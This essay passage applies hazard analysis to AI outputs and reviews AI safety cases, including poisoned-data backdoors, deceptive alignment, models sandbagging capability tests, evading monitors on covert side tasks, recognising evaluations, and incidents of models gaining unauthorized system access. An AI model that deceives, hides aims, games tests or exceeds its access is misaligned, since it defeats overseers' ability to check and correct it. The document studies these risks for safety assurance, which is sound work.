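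Even a well-measured failure rate can mislead, because it doesn't show how much fixing the observed faults will improve the system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives an example from Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety. One system has 100 possible serious faults, each of which occurs once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 possible faults, each of which occurs once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers will have seen almost all of its faults and can fix them. The second system's developers will have seen about 1% of theirs, and fixing those would lower the failure rate by only 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect, without claiming to have measured it, that language models will behave more like the second system.

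An average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who can choose inputs that cause failure. A single reachable overflow is enough, and the same malicious picture works against every program that loads the library without further protection. The policy therefore has to describe the attacker, including what they can see and how many attempts they get. If a guard misses 1% of attacks and the attempts are independent, it stops 99% of attackers who try once, but only about 5% of those who try 300 times. Giving separate rates for ordinary use and for a persistent attacker would at least show this difference.

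### Reliance without a check

A team can easily tell whether anybody tested a patch for memory errors, even if it can't tell whether the patch contains one. The hazard could therefore be defined as people relying on an output that nobody has independently checked.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that themselves carry out STPA. It lists hazards of this type, including an unlogged call to the language model and a report emailed before validation errors are resolved. Records can reveal both, and a program can block the email. The paper ties each of its safety principles for the tool to a specific point in the code that enforces it.

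On a strict reading, unchecked reliance fails the handbook's second criterion. If a patch is sound, releasing it without a test causes no loss in any environment. If it is faulty, the fault is in the system, not the environment. The analyst can solve this by moving the system boundary to put the model outside it. A department that buys an AI system from another company has no control over the model, so under the handbook's advice the model belongs to the environment. The worst-case environment then includes a model that gives a misleading analysis, and a department that relies on it without a check will suffer a loss.

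The third criterion, that a hazard must be something people want to prevent, is harder to meet. People use AI systems partly to avoid work, so unchecked reliance may describe most normal use, much as "aircraft in flight" describes normal flying. Few people would want to prevent a reader from relying on an unchecked summary of a novel. The hazard therefore has to be limited to decisions that matter, such as releasing code that reads strangers' files or spending more than a stated sum.

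The hazard statement also needs to define "check". For plans, schedules, software and other designs, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest analysing the output with a conventionally engineered tool. In one common arrangement, a language model translates a written requirement into formal language, a verification tool checks the translation for problems, and the model tries again until the tool finds none. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if the output passes, it doesn't matter how the AI system produced it.

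That principle is right for the patch, because the danger depends on what the code does, but wrong for the wage analysis, where the danger comes from how the AI system chose the result. A tool that reran the reported analysis would get the same number and pass it. A useful check would have to run the other 31 analyses or examine the log. For decisions that might involve racial or gender bias, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating the calculation with a different race or gender and comparing the answers, though they admit this is weak evidence. An operator could similarly change the sponsor and compare the results, repeating the test many times before deploying the assistant.

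The check must also be independent, so that whatever misled the AI system doesn't mislead the checker as well. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that safeguards inside a language model meet this condition, since they work from the same picture of the situation as the answer itself. External checkers have limits too:

- A design can be too original for the tool. An aerodynamic simulator may not cope with an aircraft whose left and right sides differ.
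- Some outputs, such as strategies for real-world situations, have no reliable method of analysis.
- A patient is unlikely to be able to verify an explanation of medical advice from an "AI doctor".
- People who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely.

If a record of testing is the test of safety, teams could also run token checks just to have one, such as running a fuzzer for one second. The rule can require the record to include the length of the test, the version of the code and the share of planted flaws that the same method finds, all of which an outsider can verify. But even a good check will pass some faulty patches. The library will then remain open to attack even though the team followed the rule, so a rule about checking can't replace a hazard that describes the memory error itself.

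Of the five wordings, this one gives the most reliable answer in time to act. A release system can block a patch that has no test record, and a finance office can refuse to pay for a scheme until somebody repeats the analysis.

### A state further downstream

The patch does no harm until a program opens a malicious picture. An analyst can extend the system boundary to include the people and programs that use an output, and describe the hazard at that boundary.

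Bloomfield and Rushby argue that failures of complex systems often result from drawing the boundary too narrowly. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and in both cases found previously unrecognized hazards in how the technology interacted with the people and institutions around it. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that a guard on a language model may not know whether a user who wants a text rewritten is a non-native speaker seeking help or a plagiarist. People downstream may know things that the output does not show, and the teacher who receives the text could ask the user.

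Moving the boundary can restore exact enforcement. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor that can't be exact about a delivered text can still be exact about the recipient's later action, if it can observe and stop that action. For example, an environment that halts a program just before it writes outside its reserved memory acts in time, whoever wrote the faulty code.

The main objection to writing the hazard at the system boundary is that it requires control over people and programs outside the developer's reach. A maintainer who learns that attackers are exploiting a stranger's program has feedback but can't stop the program. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the control structure is sometimes enough to expose this kind of flaw. They also warn that showing a command in the diagram doesn't mean anyone will obey it. Telling users in the release notes to reject pictures larger than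 10,000 by 10,000 pixels would prevent the overflow if everyone complied, but some users won't read the notes.

Railway law deals with this through a formal handover. Under the European Commission's 2015 regulation, the conditions for integrating equipment safely go into a hazard record and then to whoever must show that the integration is safe. The regulation also allows a less demanding design target when a failure wouldn't lead directly to an accident, provided that barriers outside the equipment keep the railway just as safe. A company that builds the image library into its own product could accept such conditions by contract, but many users of a free library have no contract with its maintainers, and a shopper has no duty to test an assistant's advice.

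Extending the boundary can also make the hazard the same as the loss. When a department pays for a scheme that doesn't raise wages, it has already wasted the money, and it may not find out for years. The department could instead write the hazard as expanding the scheme to every region before a trial in some of them has shown higher wages. Officials can tell whether this is happening and prevent it, but it is a form of unchecked reliance, with the trial as the check.

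The recommendation has a similar problem. A shop could show a comparison of vacuum cleaners before the shopper pays, which would be early enough. But someone would have to know which machine cleans better and be willing to tell the shopper, and an operator that earns money from the sponsor has little reason to.

### Fitting the wordings together

The table shows when somebody could establish each state, assuming that they have the access described.

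| What the hazard describes | Patch | Analysis | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recognizable output | Before release, for listed patterns only | Before use, but a false statement passes | Before display, but other omissions pass |
| A fact | Before release if a test finds it, otherwise perhaps after an attack | Before use, with a complete log | After many runs, with the operator's help |
| A rate | After examining about 3,000 patches | After a few hundred shuffled datasets | After about 13,000 purchases |
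| Unchecked reliance | Before release | Before the decision | Before the assistant enters service |
| A downstream state | Just before the faulty write | Perhaps years later, unless a trial comes first | At checkout, if somebody knows the better product |

No row is best in every column, but an analyst doesn't have to choose only one. The handbook allows several constraints for one hazard, and the factual wording suits the hazard best because it says what is wrong whether or not anyone has noticed. The other wordings can then supply constraints and limits. For the patch, this could give:

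- **Hazard:** A released version of the library contains a memory error that untrusted input can reach.
- **Constraint before release:** The team must not release a patch without an independent test for memory errors.
- **Constraint if the hazard occurs anyway:** The system must detect a write outside reserved memory and stop it before it takes effect.
- **Tolerated rate:** No more than one accepted patch in 1,000 may contain such an error.

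Leveson and Thomas advise against putting a particular solution into a system-level constraint, so a rule that the code must use 64-bit arithmetic would come later in the design.

The same approach works for the analysis if the department can obtain a complete log. The hazard is that the department holds a selected result, and the constraint is that it must not act on a result until somebody has compared the report with the log.

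The hazard in the recommendation is that the advice depends on payment. The constraint requires the operator to compare runs with and without the sponsor before each new version enters service. A brand preference the model learned in training would pass that comparison because it stays the same whoever pays. To name that preference as a hazard, an analyst would have to describe the model.

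## Placing the hazard in the model or in the process behind the output

If nobody can find a danger in an output, one response is to look for it in what produced the output: the model's abilities and tendencies, its training, and the instructions it received. The hazard would then be a state of the model, such as a learned preference for one brand of vacuum cleaner. A developer can present evidence about these factors in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

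### The case for looking behind the output

For the selected wage analysis, somebody has to examine the process, because the report doesn't show the selection.

Evidence about a model also applies to outputs that nobody has examined. Suppose an attacker tampers with a coding model's training data so that the model adds a vulnerability whenever a task mentions a certain bank, which happens in one task in a million. A team that examines 2,995 randomly chosen patches, enough to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is faulty, has only a 0.3% chance of seeing one from a task that mentions the bank. Finding the tampered data could expose the whole scheme. Anthropic expects narrow behaviours of this kind to be "especially difficult to catch", according to its February 2026 report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

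Older industries already base their safety arguments on the development process. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to AI safety cases that rest on the developer testing the finished model and finding nothing wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and testing its engines against bird strikes is one step among many.

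### The model as a component

The STPA handbook excludes hazards that describe a single component. In a shopping service, "the model prefers brand A" is therefore a possible cause of a hazard, like "brake failure" in a car. The rule helps analysts avoid assuming that a service is safe because its model behaves well. An operator who had ruled out every bad tendency in the model could still sell biased advice by telling the model to favour a sponsor, and a team with a well-behaved coding model could still release code containing the overflow.

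But the objection depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. The company that trains the model can draw it around its own work and write the hazard as "the company releases a model that favours a brand regardless of merit". This is a condition of the whole system, leads to a loss in some environment and is something the company wants to prevent. The shop that rents the model would list the same preference as one cause of its own hazard, biased advice. The railway signalling standard also allows the cause of a system's hazard to be a hazard of a subsystem.

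Abilities fit the criteria less well than tendencies do. A model that can find vulnerabilities helps both attackers break in and maintainers repair their code, so the ability alone resembles "aircraft in flight". It becomes a hazard only with a further condition, such as the company giving people it hasn't vetted access to the model.

### Deceptive alignment and weapons capability as hazardous events

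Feakins and colleagues use broader definitions than the handbook. They define a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and a hazardous event as one that can cause harm. A property of a model can easily be a source of harm, so the component rule doesn't apply.

The case study by Feakins and colleagues covers two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing while pursuing some other aim. The other is CBRN capability, the ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safety argument starts from the goal that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". For each event, the developer must then show controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each. They cite research that could serve as evidence, including work on filtering training data, automated auditing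 of models and classifiers that block dangerous answers.

They work through the weapons example in more detail:

1. The model's knowledge comes from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant.
2. The developer therefore uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. This reduces harmful answers but doesn't eliminate them.
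3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, a method that trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. Whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what remains.

One remaining risk in their example is that RLHF makes the model more sycophantic. A control against weapons can therefore increase a different danger that is hard to recognize in a single reply.

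Neither of the two "events" is an event in the ordinary sense, since a model's aims and abilities persist over time. An event such as "a deceptively aligned model passes its release tests and enters service" would be easier to place in time. Feakins and colleagues also call deceptive alignment a hazard, and say that its definition is less certain. They ask whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes hazardous only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. In STPA, stakeholders decide by listing losses, so an overpriced vacuum cleaner can count as a loss.

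### The evidence developers offer

Anthropic has published the most detailed attempts to argue from a model's abilities and tendencies. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes how the company planned its first report around three largely independent arguments, and why it gave up the plan:

| Planned argument | Problem |
|---|---|
| The model isn't capable of catastrophic sabotage. | If nobody monitors them, current models can already do a good deal of harm by simple means. |
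| The model doesn't intend sabotage. | This almost works, but it can't exclude rare cases in which something in the context throws the model off its usual character. |
| Staff would notice an attempt and stop it in time. | No leading developer had all the infrastructure to make this convincing. |

The plan was attractive because the error probabilities of independent arguments multiply. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only once in 1,000 cases. But a capable model with hidden aims could underperform in tests of ability and behave well in tests of intent, so two of the arguments could fail for the same reason.

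Anthropic instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety experiments or planting backdoors in code, and made dozens of smaller claims about each model and its surroundings. It talked to hundreds of people to find out who would notice odd behaviour and how quickly they would respond. Bowman says a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking turned out to matter for two or three of the pathways.

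The resulting *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk from Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible", based on three general claims (Anthropic, 2025). Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks, even when testers asked it to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations, although it might still misbehave in rare cases.

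In one of the supporting tests, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. When it could reason at length before acting, it always mentioned the side task in its reasoning, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic cautioned that better prompting might have produced a more capable saboteur. It also found the evidence more reassuring about long, secret plans than about single actions. The evidence is therefore less reassuring about planted vulnerabilities, since one can be a single line of code.

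Evidence about one model soon goes out of date. The pilot report covered Opus 4.1, a close successor, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released before it finished the report. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 put more weight on how the company trains its models. According to a summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the report's first claim is that any model produced by Anthropic's current training practices is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals".

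Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and is still unknown to the company. Four narrower claims support this main claim. Three concern earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, and the training of the models in question, while only the fourth relies on an assessment of the finished models. Together they justify more confidence than any one alone, provided that no single mistake undermines several at once. Even so, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

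### How far outsiders can check these reports

Anyone can read a patch, but outside reviewers depend on the company to show them evidence about a model's training and use. For the pilot, METR received an unredacted version and could request information from many parts of Anthropic. Bowman says that METR and an internal review team disagreed with some details or framing but accepted the conclusion.

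Later reviews have been more critical, especially of a separate argument about AI automating research. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion about the level of risk without endorsing the safety case for it.

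Reviewers' access also varies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would help competitors speed up.

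### Tests that a model can recognize

Much of the evidence about a model's tendencies comes from its outputs. A tester sets up a situation, reads what the model does and judges whether it misbehaved. If readers can't recognize the dangerous outputs, the tester has the same difficulty as the reviewer. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) describes a further "recursive challenge": a model capable of sabotage could also sabotage the tests meant to rule it out.

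Testers can avoid the first difficulty by choosing situations with a known right answer. To look for a brand preference, for example, they can swap the brand names of two vacuum cleaners and leave everything else the same. If the AI still recommends the same brand after the swap, they have found the preference without having to judge the advice itself.

The second difficulty remains if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic noticed warning signs of test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 while reviewers were still working on the pilot report. The August 2026 report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In a more recent audit, Anthropic found signs of recognition in some runs and took its main case studies from transcripts where the model didn't mention being evaluated. This precaution helps only a little,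 because a model can react to signs of a test without writing about them.

A model's ability to recognize tests can also make a safety measure look more effective than it is. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming (the covert pursuit of other aims) from over 10% to under 1%. If such training also taught a model to recognize more tests, the measured rate could fall without any improvement in ordinary use. To interpret such a fall, a reader needs to know how often the model recognized the tests before and after training.

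### What interpretability could add

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, which offers a way around the model's outputs. One of Anthropic's 2024 sketches imagines a safety case built on this. All the results in it are hypothetical, and Anthropic said that none of its sketches fully solved the problem. The developer would proceed roughly as follows:

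1. Break the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to appear together with a recognizable concept.
2. Find the features connected with deception or harmful plans.
3. Train several models to misbehave on purpose and check that these features become active every time they do. Switching the features off should also stop the misbehaviour.
4. Watch the features while the real model is in use, and end the session if one of the most worrying becomes active.

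The sketch also addresses the possibility that the model recognizes a test. The developer tells the model either that it is being tested or that nobody is watching, and adjusts truth-related features so that the model treats the statement as true. If the model behaves the same way in both conditions, it probably isn't faking its behavior for testers.

Anthropic listed serious limitations. A feature for harmful plans may also become active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The method may miss some features, and others may change during a long conversation. Adjusting the model's beliefs may produce activity unusual enough for the model to detect. Models trained to misbehave may also behave differently from a model that develops a bad tendency by accident.

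### What training records could add

Another of the 2024 sketches describes a test of whether training rewards deception. The developer gives the model a private scratchpad that has no effect on its scores, and adjusts the model until it plans to deceive in between 10% and 90% of cases. A weaker model classifies each scratchpad as deceptive or honest. If the deceptive answers earn lower scores and become rarer as training continues, the training isn't encouraging them.

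Anthropic noted that the same experiment could examine other behaviours. If OpenAI had compared the scores of flattering and frank answers before it updated GPT-4o, it might have seen that its new training signals favoured flattery. Developers can use such a test to look for the cause of a tendency without waiting for users to complain about the result.

The experiment shows less about the model itself. It relies on the assumptions that the model wasn't already deceptive before this stage of training and that the scratchpad reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that deceives in 1% of cases might also keep doing so if training neither rewards nor punishes the deception.

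Reviewers can also use training records to judge how far to trust other evidence. In the pilot report, Anthropic disclosed that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Knowing this, a reviewer will be less reassured by reasoning that looks harmless. For the same reason, the 2024 sketches rule out training a model on any measurement that the safety case needs later, since the model might learn to satisfy the measurement without losing the tendency.

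### Dangers that need no bad tendency

Even if all this evidence is sound, the image library could still contain the overflow. A model can use 32-bit arithmetic because most of the code it learned from does, with no aim beyond finishing the task. Anthropic's 2024 sketches count subtle software vulnerabilities and misleading summaries of experiments as sabotage only when the model produces them to achieve some outcome. For an accidental flaw, the developer needs evidence about the model's error rate, and the team still needs to test the patch.

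The pilot report also excludes sycophancy, code written only to pass a test, and harm in which people's intentions are central. These limits are reasonable for a report on catastrophe, but they leave out most of the steering and selection that readers are likely to meet. The sponsored assistant follows its operator's instructions, and an AI analyst may search for the most favourable result because a user asked it to. In both cases the model can be obedient, be honest in every sentence and have no hidden aims.

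### Records of instructions and origin

For these cases, records can settle questions that the text leaves open:

| Question | Record that helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI system choose among several analyses? | A log of every run, including discarded ones | Whether all the analyses share an error |
| Did the operator ask for a product to be favoured? | The instructions the model received, and the operator's sponsorship contracts | Whether the instructions changed the advice |
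| Did the assistant see a fair selection of products? | The search results passed to the model | Whether the assistant described them fairly |
| Did someone train the model to favour a brand? | The training data and the scoring rules | Whether the model acquired a preference by accident |
| Which other patches came from the same model? | The model version recorded with each change | Whether those patches contain the same error |

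An auditor may not be able to detect a sponsor's influence from the instructions alone. An operator could write "prefer quiet machines with a five-year guarantee", which doesn't name the sponsor but fits only the sponsor's product. An auditor who also has the contract can see the connection. The instructions could also be neutral while the operator's software removes the sponsor's competitors from the search results before the assistant receives them.

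Someone also has to check that the records are genuine. The company that hosts the model could store a cryptographic hash of the instructions with each answer. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. An auditor who later gets the instructions from the operator can recalculate the hash and check that it matches, so the operator does not have to publish a confidential prompt. If the host also numbers the runs, a gap in the sequence shows that the user has withheld one. A user could still produce the discarded analyses with another provider, and the log would not include them.

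A record of the patch's origin does not show whether the code is safe, but it helps once somebody has found the overflow. The model that made this mistake may have made it in other libraries too. If the team has recorded which model version wrote each change, it can check that version's other changes first.

A complete archive is useful only if people search it well. In an assessment of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, Anthropic describes using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. The search found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July 2026. But the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.
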